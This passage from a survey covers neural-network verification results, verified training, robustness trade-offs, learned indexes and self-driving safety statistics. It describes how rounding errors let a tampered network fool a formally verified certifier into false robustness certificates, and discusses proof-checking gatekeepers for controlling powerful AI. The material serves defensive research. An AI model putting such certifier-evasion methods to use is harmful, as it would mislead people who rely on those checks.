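| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
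| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence classifiers are tiny but supply almost a third of all the problems. Without them, the winner's share falls from 94% to 91%. A network's size is also a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, partly because some of those properties let only a single pixel change. It failed on 77 of 200 problems about transformers, the type of network behind language models, even though these had less than a thousandth as many parameters. Transformers contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformer problems were also harder than a random sample, because their designers had removed images on which a simple method already worked.

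The aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved. These networks advise pilots which way to turn to avoid a collision, and each has 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first verified them, some properties took days and some checks never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems under a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

The database and streaming networks are closer to the learned systems that data centres use. One kind predicts where a record is stored, and the verifier proves that the prediction is never off by more than a stated amount. But the usual design is a tree of small networks in which the first selects the next, and verifiers handle that step poorly. The test problems therefore use one large network trained to replace the tree, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the tree.

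Another set consists of 100 logic puzzles, known as 3-SAT problems, translated into networks with a single hidden layer, so that verifying the network also solves the puzzle. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and most theorists believe that no algorithm solves all such puzzles in polynomial time, so probably no verifier will be fast on every network. But four tools solved all 100 problems, some of which had dozens of variables, which suggests that a verifier, like the simplex method, can be useful despite a bad worst case.

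Verifiers can also be wrong. The winner gave one incorrect answer, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and the last-placed tool gave 955, which its author attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no such check for a claimed proof, which counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, and the designers of the transformer set had removed most images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

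### From small networks to language models

Developers rarely publish the sizes of the strongest language models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as the transformers in the competition. Even on networks trained to be easier to verify, the winning tool ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 checks, each limited to 1,000 seconds.

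Even with faster verifiers, someone would still have to specify the property to prove. The sentence classifiers in the competition detect, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The region X is the smallest box that contains the lists for several rewordings of one sentence, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

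The winner disproved 61% of these properties. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, since most points in a box are just combinations of numbers. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof covers only the small classifier and takes the language model's numbers as given. For a language model that writes its own answers, an engineer would have to define the acceptable outputs as a set of texts, which is far harder than listing the safe commands for an aircraft.

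### Canopy: verification during training

Competition tools check finished neural networks. If a check fails, engineers have to train another one, which may fail too. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) put the verifier inside the training process instead. Their system, which they later renamed Canopy, controls congestion on a computer network by setting the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit before the receiver acknowledges it. A window that is too large fills queues and causes delays, and one that is too small wastes capacity.

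Canopy builds on Orca, an earlier learned controller in which a conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, proposes a window and a neural network multiplies it by a factor between ¼ and 4. Learned controllers like this often outperform hand-written ones, but Yang and colleagues found conditions in which Orca did badly. Random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay made it leave much of a link unused. On another link, without added errors, it held the window below 50 packets when the queue was short and Cubic proposed more than 100.

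Canopy has two versions, one trained for performance and one for robustness. The performance version must not enlarge the window when recent queueing delays are all in the top quarter of their range, or shrink it when they are all in the bottom quarter. The robustness version must not change the window by more than 1% in response to a measurement error of up to 5%.

At each training step, the verifier divides the range of delays into five slices and uses interval arithmetic to bound the controller's response in each. It then gives partial credit for the share of the bounded range that meets the requirement. For example, if the window must not grow and the calculated change runs from −6 to +2 packets, six-eighths of the range meets the requirement, so the credit is 0.75. Pass-or-fail scoring would be less useful because an untrained controller fails almost every time, so its score would not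 reflect improvement. The training signal is 75% Orca's usual reward and 25% this credit.

When Yang and colleagues trained Orca in the ordinary way, for average performance, its usual reward rose but its worst-case score on the performance rules fell.

The tests ran the controllers on 22 records of changing network capacity, 18 of them artificial, and split the delays into 50 slices for a more exact check. A decision counted as certified only if all 50 slices passed. Canopy's share of certified decisions was 50–66% for the high-delay rule (2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's), 62–71% for the low-delay rule (1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's), and 44–70% for robustness, where Orca's was under 5%.

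Ordinary performance mostly improved as well. Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. Canopy used slightly more of the capacity when buffers were small, but 7.5% less on highly variable links with large buffers. Measurement errors of up to 5% reduced Orca's use of capacity by as much as 18%, but reduced it by at most 2% for Canopy's robust version. The extra checks made training almost five times slower.

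These results fall well short of a worst-case guarantee, since between 29% and 56% of the decisions remained uncertified, depending on the rule and the type of link. Some of those decisions may have satisfied the rule, because interval arithmetic overestimates the range of responses. Each certificate also covers only changes in delay, with the other measurements held at their current values, so it doesn't apply to every network the controller might meet. The rules limit single decisions, and a series of permitted decisions could still produce a long delay. Ruling that out would require a model of how the network responds.

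A monitor could fully enforce the two performance rules by blocking any forbidden change to the window. Verification adds more for robustness, because a monitor with only one measurement cannot determine how the controller would have responded to a slightly different one.

### Proofs in exact arithmetic, programs that round

Most verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. The common 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits. Near one million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.0625 apart, so a computer that adds 0.01 to 1,000,000 and then subtracts 1,000,000 gets 0.

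*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows how someone could exploit this. It examines a fast method that uses a constant L, a limit on how quickly the network's scores can change as the input changes. A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, and its margin is the lead over the next class. If the margin is greater than L × ε, changing the input by up to ε cannot change the answer. For example, with L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so a margin of 2 is safe. The check takes milliseconds, and researchers have applied the method to models with billions of parameters. But it fails to certify many robust inputs, because L has to hold everywhere and so overstates how quickly the scores change near most of them.

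Murray attacked a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that makes no rounding errors of its own. The attack added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then cancelled the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the large numbers erased small differences between scores. A search found slightly altered images that the network classified differently, refuting 24 of the certificates. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. A similar attack on a network for colour photographs produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

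The same search found no false certificates on the unaltered networks at the usual distances. Murray could construct them only for distances of about two millionths or less. Rounding is therefore mainly a danger when the network comes from someone the user has no reason to trust.

Murray's own certifier adds an allowance for rounding errors at any input within the distance ε. If rounding could shift the margin by 0.6 in the example above, the check would require a margin of more than 2.1 and reject the image. The certifier rejected every image whose certificate the attacks had refuted. It lost few correct certificates except on the colour photographs, where Murray recovered most of the lost ones by measuring the rounding errors in advance with more precise arithmetic. A computer has checked the mathematics behind the method, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

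The competition has had the same problem. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both could be right. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the stated conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. In one set of 50 problems about cruise control, the winner reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the winner must have disagreed with each of the other two on at least one problem. None of them lost points, presumably because of this rule.

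### Guaranteed safe AI

All these proofs concern a network's numerical inputs and outputs. Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with a world model, which describes how actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which states the acceptable outcomes. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification within the world model.

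In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made the related argument that people could require an AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and allow the action only if the proof passes. They reasoned that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and that simple, reliable hardware can check a proof with little computation. Nobody would have to trust the AI or analyze its network, so the network's size would not matter. Sha similarly paired an unverified sorting program with a verified checker.

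Critics accept that proofs are easy to check but doubt that anyone can state the right theorem. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules, so proofs could cover at best a rough approximation of the world over short periods. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine proofs that a drone or a DNA-synthesis machine will do no harm, but Dickson points out that nobody has such a proof for any comparable technology today.

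In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker objects that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. The speaker would rather list specific threats and work on those directly. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, adds that any specification of a concept such as harm will be incomplete. Young also proves that even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. The NP-completeness argument is weaker, since verifiers already solve many NP-complete problems of useful size.

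Defenders of formal verification replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be verifiable, and that physicists already know the fundamental laws that govern everyday life. The first reply is stronger. Chip makers follow design rules that keep a chip's behaviour close to a simple model, and proofs about software alone can stop an attacker who can reach a system only through its digital connections. Knowing the fundamental laws helps less. Engineers understand friction well, but a car's monitor may still lack information about whether the road ahead is wet. Jäger's delivery robot likewise strayed far from its path despite a correct proof, because the model left out wheel slip and delays.

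The main attempt to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched under Dalrymple in 2024. It planned to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for letting powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs. ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it had dropped the plan to fund specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities.

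*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It also concludes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now begins with cybersecurity. One early idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A good precedent is seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Proving software correct has always taken far more work for larger programs, but Ammann expects AI to reduce that work.

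The programme has therefore moved to verifying software, where Dickson's objection is weakest. A program is already a formal object, so a proof about it needs much less of a world model than a proof about a drone. These proofs cover the software that an AI writes, not what the AI itself might do. Ammann also observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to shift their attention to the specifications and assumptions, the parts that critics doubt. Certifying physical systems, including learned controllers combined with a monitor and a backup, remains a later goal.

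### Results that would settle the question

For ordinary learned components, a convincing result would be a proof of a useful limit on the behaviour of a network that a company runs. For example, a database company might prove that its learned query optimiser never picks a plan that takes more than three times as long as the conventional optimiser's. The proof would have to cover every query the database accepts, the whole network as deployed and the rounding in the machines' arithmetic, and an independent program would have to check it. The competition's database networks come fairly close, but their proofs limit only the error of a prediction, and a small error in an estimate can still lead to a very slow plan.

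Guaranteed safe AI needs a physical test. Researchers could publish a world model, a specification and a proof for a learned controller on a small, isolated electricity grid, and invite engineers and attackers to cause a blackout or damage equipment. Any harm they caused would support Dickson if it happened because the grid behaved differently from the model, and Young if the specification allowed it. If they failed after a serious effort lasting a year or more, defenders of guaranteed safe AI would have their first physical example. That example would still be a long way from an AI system that talks to people, because nobody has a world model that predicts what people will do with the system's advice.

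## How much average performance does a guarantee cost?

Networks trained to be easier to verify usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The loss from other guarantees has ranged from almost nothing, as with introsort, to most of an algorithm's average advantage. In some tasks, such as ski rental, even the best algorithm must give up some average performance for a guarantee. In others, the loss comes from current training methods or loose proofs, and better methods or tighter proofs can reduce it.

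### A loss that no classifier can avoid

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The classifier must distinguish two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. It sees one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

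Suppose there are 900 weak features and η is 0.1. A single weak feature points to the right class only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/30 but leaves the signal at 0.1, which is three standard deviations from zero, so the average is right 99.9% of the time.

An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.2, can push each weak feature towards the wrong class, turning a signal of 0.1 into one of −0.1. Their average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack.

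Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs is right on at most 19δ of attacked ones. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of unaltered inputs, where it usually conflicts with the weak features. A classifier that is 99% accurate overall can be wrong on at most a fifth of these inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of such conflicts. Under attack, the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, but the altered weak features point to the wrong answer. These inputs look just like the earlier conflicts, so the same limit applies, and the classifier is right on at most 0.2 × 95% = 19% of them. The limit rises to 76% for a classifier with 96% accuracy on unaltered inputs, and to 95% for one with 95% accuracy.

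More data would not reduce the loss, because the theorem applies even to a designer who knows the distribution exactly. But the loss depends on which attacks the guarantee has to cover, so restricting the adversary can reduce it. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) considers the same task when the adversary cannot change some of the features. If the adversary cannot change 400 of the 900 weak features, a classifier that uses only those 400 and the strong feature is about 99% accurate under any permitted attack.

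It is unclear how closely real photographs resemble this task. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier is possible. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that people score below the best models on some image tests, perhaps because those models use faint patterns that people ignore.

### What robust image classifiers lose

The usual way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training, which Redwood Research also used for its injury filter. For image classifiers, a program rather than a person searches for the small change to each training image that would mislead the classifier most. Tsipras and colleagues found that this could improve accuracy on ordinary images when training data was scarce, especially for handwritten digits, but that it reduced accuracy with the full training sets.

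Papers on robust classifiers seldom report how accurate an ordinary classifier would have been. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories. In three of the four tests, the attacker may change each colour value by a few steps on a scale of 255. In the other, the limit applies to the combined size of all the changes. The last three columns give the average loss of accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points:

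| Test and permitted change | Models | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Below best ordinary model | Below matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, combined limit | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

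The average loss is 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best ordinary model and 3.5 to 17.5 points against an ordinary model with a matched architecture. The best ordinary models often have stronger architectures, so the first comparison includes the effect of architecture as well as robustness. On ImageNet, the loss is 17.9 points against the best ordinary model and 9.5 points against the median one. The matched figures are more relevant to a designer who has already chosen an architecture.

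For 94 of the 184 models with a match, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version of the same architecture and used a related one as a proxy. This appears to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the most robust model, which is 75.13% accurate, 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%. That is the same proxy's accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10, while the median reference accuracy for CIFAR-100 is only 80.75%. The exact matches are more reliable and give an average accuracy loss of 4 to 14 points, but only ten of the CIFAR-100 models have one.

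The loss has shrunk over time, so part of it comes from the methods. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The best ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period. Better architectures probably account for some of the robust models' improvement.

On the main CIFAR-10 test, with changes of up to 8 steps, MixedNUTS had the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, at 4.27 points. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, so a designer may lose less by combining two specialised models than by training one model for both purposes.

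Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If an ordinary classifier fails on every attacked image, the average robust model on the main CIFAR-10 test loses 7.6 points of accuracy on unaltered images and gains 53.4 on attacked ones. It then makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about one image in eight is attacked. Few systems face that many attacks by chance, but someone who profits from mistakes might send them, and a mistake an attacker chooses may do more harm than an ordinary one.

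The robust accuracy in these tests is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks designed to cause misclassification. This measurement is not a guarantee, because a better attack could lower it. Tsipras and colleagues note that researchers later broke many proposed defences.

### The additional cost of a proof

Certified training makes a network easier to verify as well as more robust. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a student network to match the answers of an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture, even when an attacker has altered the image. As with Canopy, training also rewards the student for better interval bounds on its worst output. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verification competition, then tries to prove for each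 test image that no permitted change can make a correct answer wrong.

| Test and permitted change | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher under attack | Student's accuracy | Student under attack | Student, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 30% of the brightness range | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
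| TinyImageNet, 1 step | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten images for each teacher, and it could not prove a guarantee for any image within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8 steps, adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 8 points in Bunzel's comparison. Melis and colleagues lost another 20 points by making their network provably robust. Adding the two figures would be misleading because their network was small, with seven layers, and even its teacher was much less accurate than most of Bunzel's models.

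In this test, the student also withstands the attacks on slightly fewer images than its teacher, 36.7% against 42.0%. In return, the verifier can prove the result for 35.8% of images, nearly all of those on which the attacks failed. A designer therefore gives up performance on both ordinary and attacked images to gain a guarantee for about a third of them. For handwritten digits, the guarantee covers 94% of images, and performance falls by less than one point.

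Much of the loss comes from current methods when the permitted changes are small. With changes of 2 steps on CIFAR-10, an earlier method that trained only on interval bounds reached 67.5% accuracy and a proved share of 56.0%. The new student improves on those figures by about 12 and 9 points. With 8 steps, the proved share has risen only from 35.3% to 35.8%, although an unusual architecture called SortNet reaches 40.4%. Networks trained with tighter bounds usually do worse, apparently because the tighter bounds make training less stable. Researchers don't know how much of the remaining loss is unavoidable.

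### Learned indexes

Guarantees can reduce average performance much less in databases, where a program can check a model's predictions against every stored record. An index finds a record from its key, such as a customer number. The conventional index is a B+-tree, in which each node lists the keys that separate its branches. With 256 branches per node, four levels can index 200 million records. All paths have the same length, so lookups take a similar time whatever the keys are.

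A learned index uses a model to predict a record's position in the sorted list of keys, then corrects the error with a local search. If customer numbers start at 5,000 and have no gaps, the position is the number minus 5,000. Real keys have gaps and clusters, so the prediction may be far off in places. The first learned indexes had no guarantees on their speed or size.

Ferragina and Vinciguerra (2019), in *The PGM-index*, set a limit ε on the error in advance. Their program plots each key against its position, fits a straight line to as many successive points as it can without missing any by more than ε positions, and then starts a new line. To find the right line quickly, it repeats the process on the lines' first keys, producing a small tree of lines. If ε is 64, the record is always within 64 positions of the prediction, so the final search takes at most 8 comparisons. A binary search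 through all 200 million records would take up to 28.

When keys are irregular, the program stays within this limit by using more lines, and therefore more memory. This method doesn't work for an image classifier, because nobody can list all the images it will receive. In Ferragina and Vinciguerra's tests, the PGM-index was at least as fast as a B-tree and used less than a ten-thousandth of the space.

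*Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (Gæde, van der Hoog and colleagues, 2025) showed that the program may use up to 1.5 times the smallest possible number of lines, although its designers had claimed it used the minimum. The limit on the error still holds. A good bound also doesn't make an index fast in practice. *Why Are Learned Indexes So Effective but Sometimes Ineffective?* (Liu, 2024) found that the PGM-index performed worse than its theory suggested, and made lookups up to 2.31 times faster by mixing several search methods.

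Keeping the guarantee is harder when the data change. The updatable PGM-index puts new records in separate sorted batches and merges them as they fill up. Its bound on update time is an average over a long series of updates, so a single insertion may have to wait while the program merges and refits most of the data. Deletions leave markers behind, so a range query, which asks for all records between two keys, may in the worst case take time proportional to the largest number of records the index has ever held. Gæde and colleagues removed both weaknesses. In their tests, the new index took longer to update. It also used more memory, except when there were many deletions, when it used less.

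*HIRE* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned indexes with a B+-tree on sets of 200 million keys, using a mixture of queries, insertions and deletions. The learned indexes were generally faster when each query retrieved one record. When most operations were queries, ALEX, one of the three, handled 2.5 times as many operations per second as the B+-tree on predictable keys and 1.2 times as many on irregular ones. But when each query retrieved 256 neighbouring records, most learned indexes were no faster than the B+-tree. The learned indexes' slowest operations also tended to take longer than the B+-tree's.

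HIRE, the team's own index, is a balanced tree like the B+-tree. Where the keys lie close to a straight line, it uses a linear model with an error of at most 64 positions. Elsewhere it stores them in ordinary B+-tree nodes. It refits models in the background so that other operations don't have to wait. HIRE reduced tail delay by up to these amounts:

| Compared with | Irregular keys (map locations) | Predictable keys (book sales) |
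|---|---|---|
| B+-tree | 37% | 51% |
| ALEX | 68% | 56% |
| PGM-index | 85% | 88% |
| LIPP | 97% | 98% |

If these maximum reductions all refer to the same percentile, the PGM-index had about four times the B+-tree's tail delay on both sets of keys. The PGM-index has a proved limit on prediction error, but that limit covers only the final search, not the wait while batches merge. ALEX's tail delay was about twice the B+-tree's on irregular keys and slightly longer on predictable ones.

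HIRE also handled up to 2.5 times as many operations as the B+-tree on range queries, so the more tightly bounded design did better on both the average and the tail. Its conventional nodes also improved the average. Without them, HIRE handled 26% fewer operations on irregular keys and 8% fewer on predictable ones. Refitting models in the foreground raised its 99.9th-percentile delay to 4.2 times the normal value. HIRE uses about 10% more memory than a B+-tree. These are its designers' own measurements, and they don't prove a limit on the longest delay.

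### Query optimisers that slow some queries

When its model is wrong, an index can search a little further, but a learned query optimiser may choose a plan that makes the whole query much slower. In *RELOAD*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested Balsa, an optimiser that learns by trial and error, on 26 queries about films that followed patterns it had not met in training. On 15 of them, Balsa failed to beat the conventional optimiser in PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

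RELOAD trains such an optimiser by starting from settings that worked across groups of similar queries and replaying more of the recent or badly predicted examples. Lee and colleagues counted the queries that never became as fast as with PostgreSQL, or did but then slowed down again during training. RELOAD reduced this count from 16 to 9, and the 26 queries together ran 1.55 times as fast as with PostgreSQL. On another benchmark, 4 of 15 queries still had one of these problems, and the total time was about 2% longer than PostgreSQL's.

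A database could limit the delay by running both optimisers' plans on separate machines and using whichever result arrives first. Queries would take hardly any longer than with PostgreSQL alone. On the film queries, RELOAD's plans take 64% of PostgreSQL's time, so the two machines would use up to 2 × 64% = 128% of PostgreSQL's machine time. The guarantee would therefore replace a 36% saving in machine time with an increase of up to 28%.

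### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Waiting for a guarantee can also lead to more deaths if people keep using a more dangerous system while engineers work on a safer one. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios for the United States. In one, people can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles by 2060. In the other, regulators don't allow the cars until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars take 30 years to reach the same share of miles. By 2070, the early start saves 1.1 million lives and the late start saves 580,000.

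Nidhi Kalra and David Groves examined 500 scenarios and found that an early start saved more lives in the long term in all of them, and in the short term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their conclusion that the long-term result held even when they compared an early start with a milder requirement that the cars be 75% safer.

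RAND's difference of 520,000 deaths comes mostly from the later, much safer cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that are 90% safer account for 80% of miles, they prevent about 0.8 × 0.9 × 37,000, or 26,600, deaths a year. Losing 20 such years would mean roughly 530,000 more deaths, which is close to RAND's figure. The first cars, if they were 10% safer and drove 5% of miles, would prevent only about 185 deaths a year. RAND's result therefore depends on the assumption that selling imperfect cars early brings very safe ones sooner, because the cars learn from the miles they drive.

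Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably between the two extremes. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, though RAND says neither influenced the work.

Robotaxis now provide relevant evidence, although the cars did not go on sale in 2020 as RAND's early scenario imagined. Waymo (2026) reported that in more than 220 million miles without a human driver, through March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Through June, over about 271 million miles, it reported a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

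On this measure, Waymo has passed the 90% that RAND expected in 2035. It needed only a tiny fraction of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year to get there. This weakens the argument that the public must first accept cars barely safer than human drivers, and makes it harder to justify keeping Waymo's current cars off the road until someone can prove more about them.

The comparison is imperfect because RAND's estimate concerns deaths, while Waymo's figure combines deaths with serious injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the March figures was peer reviewed, but that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's record therefore provides little evidence about rural roads or other companies' cars.

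Waymo estimated that its cars, driving 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If regulators took that fleet off the road for a year to obtain stronger assurance of its safety, and people drove the same miles instead, there would be about 46 more such crashes. With ten times the mileage, there would be about 460. A pause could still be worthwhile if it uncovered a fault, shared by every car, that would have caused more harm than that. If engineers can work on the safety proof while the cars keep driving, they can avoid most of these extra crashes.

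## Can measured failure rates replace a worst-case proof?

Waymo argues that its cars are safe by counting crashes, since nobody has proved a limit on what the cars might do. Most learned systems are also judged by counting failures, without such a proof. These counts can be strong evidence, depending on the number of trials and where the test inputs came from.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If this chance is below 5%, a system that fails that often would very probably have failed by now. A clean record of n trials then gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the number of clean trials needed is

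n ≈ 3/p.

Under the rule of three, if a system handles n requests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. It therefore takes 30,000 requests without a failure to show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, and 3 million to show that they are rarer than one in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the test does produce failures, the 3 becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, at 95% confidence. Redwood Research's final injury classifier, for example, missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, so with 95% confidence its true miss rate on such stories is below 6.3/2,447, or about one in 390.

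The same formula shows why road safety is hard to measure. American roads have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that researchers at RAND calculated the same distance in 2016 for a self-driving fleet with no deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

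Even a very safe fleet might not pass this test. If the cars were twice as safe as human drivers, they would cause an average of 1.5 deaths over the test distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none. Cars 90% safer than human drivers would pass about three times in four. Small improvements take much longer to detect. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need roughly 6 billion miles for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer at all. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, puts the required distances at hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concludes that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

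Waymo has since driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, but while carrying passengers rather than in testing before release. Its record is most informative about serious-injury crashes, which are more common than deaths. Its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three observed crashes, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 7.8, still 87% below 58. This calculation assumes that the human figure is exact and that every Waymo car drove the same way throughout. Strictly, the count should start again whenever an update changes how the cars drive.

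### Measuring how bad the failures are

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures occur, but not on how bad they are. Scheduler B from the earlier comparison loses its advantage if its rare slow requests become more common or much slower. A designer therefore needs a measure that covers both frequency and severity.

Suppose an engineer tests three scheduling rules on the same 20 workloads and records the delay in seconds:

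| Rule | 18 ordinary workloads | Two slowest | Mean | 90th percentile | Mean of worst 10% | Single worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 each | 20 and 60 | 13.0 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Q | 10 each | 55 and 55 | 14.5 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
| R | 7 each | 20 and 100 | 12.3 | 7 | 60 | 100 |

R ranks best on both the mean and the 90th percentile, though its slowest workload takes 100 seconds. The percentile would be the same if that workload took an hour, because it depends only on where the worst 10% begins. Q ranks best on the worst case, although Q is slow twice and P only once. That ranking depends entirely on one observation per algorithm, so another test might well reverse it.

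The mean of the worst 10% favours P. This is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level 0.9. In general, for a level β between 0 and 1,

CVaR_β(X) = 1/(1 − β) × ∫ q_u(X) du, with u running from β to 1,

where q_u(X) is the value that X stays at or below in a fraction u of cases. For rule P, q_u is 20 between 0.90 and 0.95 and 60 above that, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 60)/0.1 = 40. Setting β to 0 gives the mean, and as β approaches 1 the measure approaches the worst case.

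### Rules written by a language model

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR to choose among scheduling and packing rules written by a language model. Its system, TAILOR, searches for programs much as AlphaEvolve does. Most such systems score a program by its average result. TAILOR runs each new rule and the existing baseline on the same workloads, takes the difference in cost on each, and averages the worst 5% of these differences. It compares the rules this way because a high cost may only mean that the workload was hard, in which case even a perfect rule would have a high cost.

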